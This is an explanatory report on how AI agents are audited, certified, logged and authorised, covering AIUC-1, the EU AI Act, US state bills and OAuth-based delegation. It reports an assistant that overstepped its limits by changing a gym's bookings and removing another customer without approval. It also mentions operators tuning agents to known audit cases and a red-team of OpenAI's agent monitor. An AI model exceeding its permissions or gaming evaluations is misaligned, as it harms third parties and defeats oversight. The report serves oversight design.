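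Auditors with less access than an employee can still find things that outsiders could not. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The public could not have run that test, and a full account of it would have helped an attacker.

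### How much has to stay secret

Protecting personal data is the clearest reason for confidentiality. A full record of the email agent's work contains the customer files it read, so publishing the record to investigate a leak would repeat the leak on a larger scale. But this justifies removing names and file contents, not hiding that the agent sent a message or that nobody approved it.

Trade secrets are harder to define narrowly. Anthropic counts details of its training and computing power among them, which a competitor could use but an auditor may also need to judge a risk. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap had led to disputes and redactions. If the company alone decides what counts as a trade secret, it can withhold embarrassing evidence by calling it one. Apollo's terms partly address this danger by barring OpenAI from requesting a redaction merely because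 a finding is unfavourable, but OpenAI may still redact the evidence behind a conclusion.

The argument for secret tests is different, because they must be hidden from the company under audit. Suppose an operator obtains the 1,000 cases an auditor plans to use and corrects its agent's behaviour on exactly those. The agent then passes all of them but still leaks data in 4 per cent of new cases. If the auditor has kept back another 100 cases, the chance that the agent passes them all is 0.96^100, or less than 2 per cent. A fairly small reserve of secret cases therefore protects an audit even when the criteria are public.

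Evaluators have begun to use confidential tests. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AILuminate, a privately administered safety benchmark with reserve prompts that its makers can rotate into use. It also quotes Google DeepMind researchers on a method under which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This matters because the company that hosts a model can ordinarily read whatever an auditor sends it. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried running evaluations inside protected hardware so that neither side sees the other's secrets, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials covered only small systems outside production.

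Confidentiality also keeps the public from distinguishing a careful auditor from one that defers to its client. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this, citing Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as warnings of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. In other industries, the usual threshold for concern is a single client providing 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees. A firm with equal-sized clients would need at least ten to stay within the 10 per cent threshold, or seven to stay within 15 per cent. There are barely that many frontier developers, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold for AI may have to be higher. Auditors of ordinary operators would have thousands of possible clients and could easily meet the usual threshold.

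Even a nonprofit evaluator that accepts no fee depends on the company to let it back in next year. Evaluators also depend on employees, who can tell them which documents to ask for. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two also said that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. If so, evaluators may not learn about problems they should investigate.

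The terms of access can also shape the findings. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may interview and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Mother Jones has an interest here because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but these terms come from Apollo's own announcement. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. Apollo has a milder version of this power, since it may report that OpenAI declined an attestation.

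To address the problem of unchecked auditors, they mainly propose an oversight body modelled on the one the United States created for the auditors of listed companies after Enron. It would inspect audits and could withdraw an auditor's credentials. Another auditor with the same access should also be able to repeat the key steps and reach a similar conclusion. Until such a body exists, outsiders can judge an audit by little except the evaluator's reputation and whatever it can publish.

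### Public criteria, confidential evidence, published findings

Much of the conflict eases if different parts of an audit have different readers. The criteria can be public, so anyone can object to a weak one. The evidence and test cases can stay confidential, while the auditor publishes its conclusions, what access it had and which questions it could not answer. Brundage and colleagues propose something close to this, in which the auditor attests that the public summary is fair and disputes over redactions go to arbitration.

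METR's reviews show how confidential audits work in practice. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR used a version of Anthropic's risk report that included five passages missing from the public one, and tried to mark each conclusion that rested on non-public evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers learn from this statement whether the missing material mattered, but they have to trust METR's judgment.

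An operator could treat an agent's record in a similar way. For the disputed email, it could publish the time, the name of the mail tool and the result, but replace the recipient and the text with hashes. A hash is a fingerprint of data, easy to compute but impractical to reverse. A customer with a copy of the email could compute the hashes and confirm that they match the published entry, while a stranger would learn nothing about the contents.

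Hashing alone doesn't protect short fields. A six-digit customer number has only a million possible values, and a laptop can hash all of them in seconds to find the match. The usual remedy is to add a long random value to the field before hashing it and to disclose that value only to people entitled to check. The customer then depends on the operator or the auditor to hand over the value. Hashing a message also doesn't hide when it was sent, and a message sent a minute after someone's hospital appointment may identify the patient by its timing alone.

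The larger drawback is that outsiders would have less chance to notice what the auditor overlooked. With hashed fields, the record of Trestman's treatment planner would still show that the operator's code had requested 100 plans for one patient and used one, but not that many of the rejected plans were better. A patient's lawyer or a volunteer's watchbot might find the number suspicious, but only the approved auditor could read the plans, and that auditor might have accepted the operator's explanation. Giving a second auditor the right to open the same evidence would reduce the risk. Brundage and colleagues require several accredited auditors only at AAL-3 and above.

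## The case for standards boards, certification and legal duties

An auditor who can read all of an operator's private records may still ask for too little evidence or judge the agent against a weak company policy. Someone has to decide what auditors must check and who may be an auditor. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving that job to a permanent AI Audit Standards Board. No such board exists yet, but private certification schemes do part of the job, and legislators have begun to require some records and audits.

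### A board that can revise its own standards

Manheim and colleagues find fault with every existing way of checking AI systems. Transparency alone does not reduce risk, because someone still has to act on the information. Internal audit easily becomes "safety-washing", in which a company uses an audit mainly to look responsible. They consider external audit better, but it needs a credible standard, and they don't trust the industry to write one. They worry that the Frontier Model Forum, for example, could let AI companies keep control of the standards they have to meet.

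They object to fixed rules because AI systems change so quickly. Until early 2023, they write, people assumed that a model that could only output text could not carry out a multi-stage project. Then a program called AutoGPT combined several instances of a language model to pursue multi-step plans, which no internal audit of the model had tested for. AutoGPT was in effect a new harness, and a standard that covered only the model would have missed it.

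Ordinary standards committees would struggle to keep up with AI agents. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, a standard often takes 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication. A standard proposed when AutoGPT appeared would have come out between about autumn 2024 and spring 2026.

A standing board could issue guidance in the meantime. Its model would be the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which American companies and their accountants routinely ask for guidance on new accounting questions. The AI board would work mainly from principles and keep the detailed rules beneath them adjustable. For an agent that emails summaries of customer files, a principle might be that the operator can show on whose authority each message left the company. A rule might list the fields to log for each email. If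 the agent switched to a chat service, the email rule would no longer fit, but the principle would still apply while the board wrote a new rule.

Another drawback of numerical limits, which Manheim and colleagues take from work on safety regulation, is that companies drift towards them. If a rule allowed one leak in 10,000 messages, an operator whose agent leaked once in 50,000 could save money by weakening its filter and still comply.

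The board would also help auditors negotiate with clients. Manheim and colleagues accept that auditors may have to sign confidentiality agreements, but they want the agreements to be public, so that readers know what an auditor could not disclose. An audit firm that insists on this term may lose the client to one that doesn't. If the board made the term standard, no firm would lose business by asking for it.

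Manheim and colleagues think an audit should establish facts and leave requirements to lawmakers. A company whose accounts show more debts than assets may be insolvent, but it has not failed its audit. A company that misleads the auditor does fail, and the report should include the false statement even if the company later corrects it. If an auditor finds that the email agent can send customer data to any address, the report should describe the fault even if the operator fixes it the next morning, because a company that relies on auditors to find its faults has not built a safe system. Manheim and colleagues would even be suspicious of a company with no record of its own staff catching problems.

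Elsewhere in the paper, however, they want standards-setting groups to define tests that a model must pass, and to halt its development or release if it fails. A body that only establishes facts could not do this without a regulator or a contract to enforce its tests.

### Lessons from aviation, nuclear power and accounting

The proposal borrows from several industries. Aviation regulators ask employees how seriously their company takes safety, and nuclear regulators examine a plant's safety culture as well as its equipment. The US Food and Drug Administration regularly inspects drug manufacturers and publishes the results. In each case, inspectors would learn too little from the finished product alone. A similar audit of the email agent's operator would examine what authority staff have to stop the agent, what the register of known risks contains, and how the operator treats employees who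 report a near miss.

These examples support audits of the whole process better than they support an independent board. Aviation, nuclear and drug regulators are government agencies with legal powers, whereas Manheim and colleagues prefer a board outside government because it could adapt faster. FASB is a closer match because it is private, but it sets standards for how companies prepare accounts. A different body, which the United States created after Enron, sets the standards for auditing listed companies. FASB's standards bind listed companies because the American securities regulator recognises them, and an AI board would likewise need someone else to make its standards compulsory. Manheim and colleagues suggest this might happen gradually, with customers writing a private standard into their contracts, as they often do with ISO standards, and regulators adopting it later.

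Safety culture may not transfer easily either. An airline that crashes loses customers, so its managers have a business reason to listen to auditors. The operator of Trestman's treatment planner profits when patients receive cheap and inferior plans. Its managers might answer every question about safety culture well and still keep the rule that selects those plans.

Any standards body risks capture by the companies it is supposed to restrain. ITU reports that staff of the largest technology companies spend up to 80 hours a week on standards work, while civil society groups, small firms and many delegations from poorer countries lack the money and time to take part. Manheim and colleagues would give seats to people harmed by AI systems as well as to those who benefit from them. They concede that a board working in the open would not solve capture, but argue that it would at least let everyone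 see whether standards were improving.

A seat on the board is of limited use to a consumer group that can spare one employee for one day a week, so it matters who pays the members. Manheim and colleagues leave the board's funding, structure and governance to a coalition that would include the AI companies. The coalition would also decide whether the board accredits auditors or only publishes standards. The companies could therefore influence the board before it writes any standards.

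A standing board could meet the objection about delay by issuing guidance quickly, but that would make capture harder to prevent. A group that can't afford to follow one committee for three years would find it even harder to comment on new guidance every few months. IPIE's *Towards A Global AI Auditing Framework* (2025), from an international panel of researchers, proposes common global auditing rules, partly because audits today rarely involve independent auditors. Such rules would spare companies conflicting national requirements, but they would also require a board to hear from more interests.

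### What AIUC-1 requires of an agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Unlike the committees ITU describes, AIUC reviews its standard every quarter. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by Mindgard, a company that sells security tests, notes that a revision in January 2026 added controls for voice agents.

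AIUC and outside auditors divide the work, as AIUC explains in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its July 2026 response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which brings together the world's financial authorities. Auditors accredited by AIUC assess the controls of the company seeking certification. AIUC tests the agent, reviews the evidence and issues the certificate. Schellman (2026), an American audit firm, announced in February that it was the first authorised auditor. Others now include BSI, Britain's national standards body, which offers an *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* service, and the accounting firm Sensiba, whose accreditation is provisional.

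Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the steps to AIUC-1 certification. The company chooses which agents to include, usually starting with the riskiest. AIUC looks for missing policies and safeguards and helps the company add them. It then attacks the agent using scenarios modelled on real incidents, and finally an auditor judges whether the evidence meets the standard. Most companies finish in four to eight weeks. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from a certified vendor of customer service agents, the certificate lasts 12 months but lapses unless the agent is retested at least every three months.

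AIUC's response to the Financial Stability Board illustrates the standard with an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. A company seeking certification has to restrict the agent to approved tools and to the limits set for its identity. As evidence, it can provide the configuration that authorises each tool, the transaction limits and the tool-call records. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control, so a company can be certified without it. The resulting report lists the findings, the fixes and the remaining risk, and the company that uses the agent decides whether that risk is acceptable.

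Quarterly tests examine an agent's conduct much more closely than a review of company policy would, but they only show how the agent behaved on the days it was tested. If a change to the email agent introduces a fault at a random moment between two tests, the fault will last a month and a half on average before the next test. At 10,000 summaries a month, the agent will have sent about 15,000 by then, and it will send more if the test misses the fault.

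The certificate is less useful for investigating one of those messages. myctrl.tools' *Log model activity* reproduces the logging requirement as of spring 2026. A company had to log the system's processes, actions and outputs "where permitted", set retention periods, and control who could read the logs. An auditor might accept a screenshot of the logging configuration, or a few sample entries, as evidence. Protecting logs against later changes and detecting missing entries were supplemental. An operator could therefore be certified while keeping a log it could edit, even if the auditor had never read the entry for the disputed email.

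### What an ISO certificate adds

An auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, might ask who approves a new tool for the email agent, how the operator assesses the risk and whether managers review incidents. Schellman, which audits against both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, describes 42001 as the foundation for the whole organisation and AIUC-1 as a closer examination of a particular use. An operator whose agent behaves well may still have no plan for when it misbehaves, so a buyer has some reason to ask for both certificates.

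ISO/IEC 42006 governs the certifiers that examine companies. ISO lists competence, impartiality, conflicts of interest, liability and financing among its subjects. NABCB, an Indian accreditation board, assesses certifiers using its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which makes each certifier responsible for its own impartiality and forbids it to let commercial or financial pressure affect its work. Quinn (2025) reports that BSI hopes the standard will prevent a "wild west" of unchecked vendors.

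The 42006 standard covers only audits of management systems against 42001. *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, from ICAEW, a British body for chartered accountants, warns that people sometimes mistake it for a standard for all AI audits. Someone auditing the email agent's log would have to look elsewhere for a method. Legara points accountants to ISAE 3000, an international standard for giving assurance on matters other than past financial information. It governs how a professional reaches and reports an opinion, but the criteria for what an agent should have done must come from another source.

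### Conflicts of interest

AIUC-1 has no outside accreditor like NABCB; AIUC itself decides who may audit against the standard. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, identifies further weaknesses in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to certify. The vendor also chooses the auditor, which has a reason to keep its client happy. Above all, AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser compares this to companies paying the agencies that rated their debt before the 2008 financial crisis, a practice that contributed to inflated ratings.

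AIUC's help with preparation makes the problem worse. In Schellman's account, AIUC helps a client close the gaps in its safeguards and then tests the result. ForHumanity's licence would not allow one firm to do both. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant. This keeps the final audit separate from the preparation, but AIUC still both advises the client and tests its safeguards.

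AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because claims against certified agents would cost AIUC money. The strength of that reason depends on how much of the claims AIUC pays. Suppose AIUC earns $50,000 by certifying a careless vendor whose agent will cause an average of $200,000 in extra claims. AIUC loses $150,000 if it pays all of those claims, but if other insurers pay nine-tenths of them, AIUC pays $20,000 and gains $30,000. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), a press release about a voice-agent company, describes the policy as one that "leading insurers" offer. If those insurers pay most of the claims, they have more reason than AIUC to insist on strict tests.

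Audit firms can have several roles too. KPMG obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for one of its own agents and agreed to join the consortium of security executives that helps shape the standard. AIUC's co-founder spoke of "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship". If KPMG later audited other companies against AIUC-1, it would be applying a standard it had helped shape and had a commercial interest in seeing respected. BSI publishes standards and sells certification against them, though three accreditation bodies in different countries oversee its work on ISO/IEC 42001.

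The American accountants' institute, the AICPA, may give AIUC's scheme more outside authority. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported on 19 October that the two organisations had created a joint certification, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The Journal of Accountancy describes it as a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027. The AICPA already governs SOC 2, a widely used report on how service companies protect data, and AIUC has presented its own standard as an equivalent for agents. Yet accountants have warned in the Journal of Accountancy that promises of "fast and easy" reports are damaging the credibility of SOC audits, which suggests that a professional body's standard does not necessarily remove the pressure on auditors to please the clients who pay them.

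One remedy would be to stop vendors from choosing their auditors. AIUC could collect a fee from every vendor into a common pool, much like the one in the trial with environmental auditors, and assign an auditor at random. AIUC would still test and certify, so another body would have to take over those jobs or supervise them.

AIUC discloses its commercial interest in third-party audits. It also warned the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods could create false confidence across many institutions at once. That warning applies to its own scheme, because certified agents that all pass the same tests may all share a fault that the tests miss.

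### Will buyers and insurers create the demand?

The argument that the market will drive certification comes mainly from people who sell certification. In an interview for *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, argued that insurance creates a financial incentive to reduce risk. Drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags, and in his view vendors whose agents pass an audit could get better terms too. He cited insurers' past role in product testing and car crash tests, and predicted a $500 billion market for insuring agents by 2030.

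There is some evidence of demand for certification. ElevenLabs announced in February 2026 that it had become the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1, after its agents went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. Schellman reports that corporate buyers increasingly ask vendors how they govern AI. KPMG names Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the certified companies. None of this shows that certified agents cause fewer losses or that insurers charge less to cover them. Insurers would need several years of claims to tell whether losses are lower, and a model or harness may change many times in that period.

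Zeltser is more cautious than Kvist. He thinks a vendor's best reason to seek the certificate would be demand from buyers. He advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly test results. A large company can do this before signing a contract, but the person whose file the agent later summarises has no say in the purchase and will probably never see the report.

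### What the EU's AI Act makes companies keep

The AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that forms part of some regulated products. An agent that only summarises customer files for a manager would probably not be high-risk, although it handles personal data. It could become high-risk if the operator used the summaries to decide who should receive a loan. The treatment planner would probably count as a medical device and therefore be high-risk.

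Article 12(1) requires a high-risk system to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its life. Article 12(2) states what the log is for. It must capture events relevant to three tasks: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and the deployer's monitoring of its operation. (The provider is the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. The deployer is roughly what other writers on agents call the operator.)

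Only Article 12(3) lists particular fields: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. These fields apply to remote biometric identification, such as a system that searches for a face in a crowd, and are not a minimum for every agent. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format with mandatory fields for the agent's identity, the type of action and the outcome, none of which Article 12 lists for agents in general. ISO/IEC 24970 and the draft European standard prEN 18229-1 are meant to add detail on logging.

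Article 12 does not settle what is relevant to the purposes in Article 12(2). A regulator could reasonably hold that the treatment planner's 99 rejected plans are relevant, because the risk to patients comes from how the code chooses among plans. An operator might answer that it needs to log only the plan it used. Article 12 also does not expressly require that a log reveal later edits.

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A patient who complained after eight months might therefore find that the logs had been lawfully deleted. When a model developer runs some of an agent's tools on its own servers, the deployer may control only some of the logs, and an investigator would have to ask both companies for the full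 record.

The main readers of these logs are the companies themselves and the authorities. A regulator can obtain a provider's logs by making a reasoned request. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation, but not to the logs. Providers and deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million.

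The Act requires less outside auditing than its reputation suggests. For most of the listed high-risk uses, the provider checks its own conformity without a notified body. The 2026 amendments known as the digital omnibus postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date would apply to the treatment planner.

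### Audits in American law, the White House accord and British guidance

American states have paid more attention to the audit itself. Illinois's SB 315, aimed at large developers of frontier models, provides for annual audits from 2028. This addresses the complaint by Brundage and colleagues that outside checks depend on contracts a company can decline to sign. It would do little directly for the customer whose details an agent sent out in an email, since the firm that deployed the agent is usually not a frontier developer.

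California has considered something close to Manheim's board. A bill analysis from the California State Assembly, which appears to concern SB 813, describes a commission that would develop standards for assessing AI systems and models. Its members would include an academic expert on AI safety and representatives of civil society, workers and a business with fewer than 100 employees. The president of the state's accountancy board and the attorney general, or people they designated, would also have seats. Members would serve renewable four-year terms. Fixed seats partly answer the objection about capture, because a large company could not outnumber the other members by sending more staff. But the governor would appoint several members, so a governor close to the industry could still shape the commission.

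Another problem is who may call themselves an auditor. The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish a list of them and take reports of misconduct. Buyers could use the list to check an auditor's standing without relying on the word of the vendor or AIUC, though enrolment alone would not show that the auditor was competent.

The federal commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". It calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that ignored it would face embarrassment, and perhaps political pressure, but no legal penalty. The signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so the accord, like the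 Illinois bill, concerns the companies that build the leading models rather than the thousands that deploy agents.

In October 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of financial firms that register the agents they deploy. A register gives an auditor a list to start from, though it does not record what an agent did. If a bank had 40 agents on its register and a certificate that covered three, the auditor would know to ask about the other 37. Under AIUC-1, the vendor chooses which agents the certificate covers.

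| Scheme or law | Who is covered | What is recorded or audited | Who examines it | Force and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, with 42006 for certifiers | Organisations that seek a certificate | The management of AI across the organisation | A certification body, which an accreditation body can assess | Voluntary unless a contract requires it |
| AIUC-1 | Vendors and operators that seek a certificate for chosen agents | Safeguards, logging arrangements and behaviour under test | An auditor accredited by AIUC, and AIUC itself | Voluntary; lasts 12 months if quarterly tests continue |
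| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs, usually kept for at least six months | The companies, and authorities on request | Fines; from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models | An annual audit | An auditor | Audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | AI systems and models under assessment | Standards for the assessments | A state commission writes the standards | A bill to create the commission |
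| California AB 1405, 2025 text | AI auditors | Enrolment and reports of misconduct | A state agency | A duty to enrol |
| White House accord | Six technology companies | Internal controls and outside audit | An external auditor and a board committee | Voluntary; no legal penalty |
| FCA examples | Financial firms | Registers of agents | The firm | Examples of practice, from October 2026 |

Until the European duties begin, a business that buys an agent can get most of the same protection by contract. It can require the vendor to log every message, keep the log for two years and open it to an auditor the buyer chooses. A vendor that broke those terms would owe the buyer damages, whether or not it held a certificate. The people named in the customer files are not parties to the contract, so they would depend on the buyer to enforce it.

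## The case for identity, permissions and liability

Audits, certificates and contract claims mostly deal with harm that has already happened. In August 2026 ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), the assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval and could not reverse the change. An audit might have established what happened, but too late to help the other customer. A booking system that let the assistant change only its own user's reservations would have protected that customer's place.

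People who reason from cases like this would first work on identifying which agent is acting, limiting what it may do and settling who pays for harm. For example, if the mail server lets the agent that summarizes customer files send email only to company addresses, the server checks all 10,000 messages a month before they leave, whereas an auditor might read a sample weeks later. Most of these people also want records, so they disagree with supporters of audits mainly about what to build first.

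### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

An agent identifier tells certain parties that an AI agent is involved, and sometimes which one. Designers must decide which outputs carry it, who can see it and whether it points to a particular agent. In a request to another company's software, the identifier can be a header, a short line of data sent with the request. In an image, it would be a watermark, which a hostile user may easily remove. The email agent could put a unique number in the header of every message. A recipient could then quote the number in a complaint, making it harder for the operator to blame an employee. But anyone could copy a plain number into a forged email, so Chan and colleagues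 suggest that unique identifiers may need cryptographic proof of origin.

An identifier can also link to an "agent card", which might give test results for the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the names of its user, developer and deployer. If people reported an agent for financial scams, a regulator could match the identifier in its transactions to a card and ask the deployer to shut the agent down. A fuller card takes more work to analyse and intrudes more on the user, so Chan and colleagues would ask for more detail only for riskier activities.

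In real-time monitoring, software examines an agent's actions as they occur and flags or blocks some of them. It doesn't have to store anything, which matters to business customers who don't want a supplier to keep their data. However, it can catch only problems that are detectable immediately, so it works best for clear rules such as a spending limit or a ban on a particular tool. Some problems appear only across many agents. For example, thousands of agents moving money quickly could overload a market, even though one doing so may be harmless. A monitor could use identifiers to add up their activity, then pause an agent above some threshold until its user confirms the action, much as banks hold suspicious payments.

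Activity logs help with slower investigations. An agent's deployer and the providers of its tools can both keep them. The deployer's log may show more about how a tool changes the agent's overall behaviour, while the tool provider's may show more about the effects of the tool itself. A hiring agent's bias might become apparent only after several years of recruitment, so logs may have to outlast the agent that produced them, and investigators may need to join the logs of successive agents that did the same job. Keeping logs for that long raises privacy concerns, because a log of everything an agent does for someone is close to a log of that person's life. Chan and colleagues would limit both the detail and the number of records each reader can see. A researcher might get only totals, while an investigator with an approved request could read identifiable entries.

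Companies whose services agents need could enforce these measures without waiting for a regulator. A bank could refuse any agent that lacks an identifier from a deployer it trusts, which would push even people who run agents on their own computers to get one. Chan and colleagues warn that an agent could get around this by posing as a person on the bank's ordinary website. They also warn that if banks trusted only a few deployers, users would have to accept those deployers' terms, including excessive logging. As a partial remedy, they suggest free, open-source identifiers, modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites. They do not recommend immediate adoption and ask for more research into the side effects.

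### From a person's approval to a service's check

An identifier shows which agent is acting but not whether anyone authorised the action. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose to fill that gap by extending two protocols already in wide use. OAuth 2.0 lets a person allow one online service to use data held by another, for example when a calendar program reads an airline booking. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the person is. Both rely on tokens, which are small pieces of data that a service can check for authenticity. For the email agent, the procedure would run as follows:

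1. The manager logs in to an OpenID Provider, a service that vouches for its users' identities. The provider issues a signed token that identifies her.
2. She registers the agent with the provider. The agent receives its own token, with a unique identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities and limits.
3. She approves and signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens and states what the agent may do and when the permission expires. It can also contain the address of a log.
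4. The agent presents the tokens when it asks the customer database for a file.
5. The database verifies the tokens and confirms that the permission is still valid. It then compares the request with the permission and either returns the file or refuses.

In ordinary OAuth 2.0, a separate authorization server issues the permission after the person approves it. That server can log each authorization grant, including who approved it, for which agent and until when. This log entry does not pass through the agent's harness, so an investigator could compare it with the harness's records.

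South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as files and tools, from limits on tasks. Permissions work better for resource limits because ordinary software can enforce them, as with a rule that the agent may read customer files and send mail only within the company. A language model has to interpret a task limit, such as an instruction to include only what the manager needs, and may get it wrong. South and colleagues would therefore rely mainly on resource rules. The manager could write her wishes in plain English, and a language model would turn them into formal rules for her to check before they took effect. These rules would stop a summary from going to an outside address, but they would not stop an unnecessary medical detail from reaching the right manager.

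The system could ask a person about every doubtful case, but people tire of answering. If the manager spent ten seconds approving each of 10,000 emails, she would spend almost 28 hours a month on it and would probably soon stop reading them. South and colleagues call this "prompt fatigue" and would save such requests for rare or sensitive actions. (A confirmation of this kind, unlike a grant, may leave no trace outside the harness.)

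The design by South and colleagues also lets the OpenID Provider see every service the agent uses, which could amount to a detailed profile of the user. They discuss an alternative, verifiable credentials, which let an agent disclose only the facts a service needs and do not depend on one central provider. Verifiable credentials would need more work to match the existing tools for renewing and withdrawing permission.

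Work that passes between agents is harder to authorise. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a study of standards for agents, OAuth 2.0 assumes that a person consents at the time and that permission passes only once, from one client to one server. If the email agent hands a file to a translation agent, and the translation agent queries the database with the manager's token, the database will record that the manager made the query. *AI Identity* reports that no widely deployed token carries a verifiable chain from the manager through both agents. AIMS, an Internet Engineering Task Force draft that also proposes fields for audit logs, was still at an early stage in April 2026.

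### What governments advise

The most detailed official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (1 May 2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with two agencies from the United States and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The paper advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

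Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, with keys that no other agent shares. The organisation should keep a registry of trusted agents, regularly compare it with the agents running, and refuse access to any that are unregistered. If a bank has registered 40 agents and finds 43 running, its systems should block the three unregistered ones. A central policy check should approve or refuse each action, because a permission that was right when the agent started may be wrong an hour later. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. When one agent delegates work to another, the permission it grants should expire, and the organisation should have a record of the whole chain of grants. High-stakes actions should require both a person's approval and agreement among several agents.

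The agencies include records among these controls. They want the organisation to isolate agents so that the agents cannot write to the logs, and to state in its policies who is legally accountable. They warn that long reasoning chains produce huge, repetitive logs in which a reviewer may struggle to find anything useful. They also warn that if someone misuses an agent that has too many permissions, the log entries can look legitimate, because the agent had permission for each step. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that organisations should be able to review, audit and, where necessary, reverse what an agent does.

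This is advice, and many operators will not follow its first recommendation. An agent that reads customer files handles sensitive data, so it would probably fall outside the tasks the agencies consider suitable. Trestman's treatment planner certainly would. An operator that deploys such an agent can still use the technical controls, but it can't claim that the agencies endorsed the deployment.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, has begun work on agent identity but does not yet have a finished design for operators to follow. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents, and outlines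 a project to adapt existing access management systems, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk by a co-author. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of those comments and invites more on a rolling basis.

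### Who pays, and what a court would need to know

Identity and permissions reduce harm without eliminating it, so someone has to pay for the harm that remains. One proposal starts from the law of agency, which determines when a person or company (the principal) is liable for what someone else does on its behalf. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be liable for an act that a reasonable outsider would think it had authorised, even if it had not. South and colleagues point out that courts have yet to settle how this applies to AI agents. They cite the case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The airline lost because the chatbot was part of its website and the airline was responsible for the information it gave the public.

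South and colleagues want verifiable delegation to replace guesswork about what an agent appears authorized to do. They compare it to the security procedures that parties can agree on under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 American states have adopted. If one party skips an agreed procedure that would have caught an error, the other may be able to avoid the error's consequences. Suppose a supplier agrees to check the delegation token of a buyer's agent before accepting any order over $1,000. The agent orders 100 machines when its token allows ten, and the supplier ships all 100 without checking. The buyer would have a good argument for returning the other 90.

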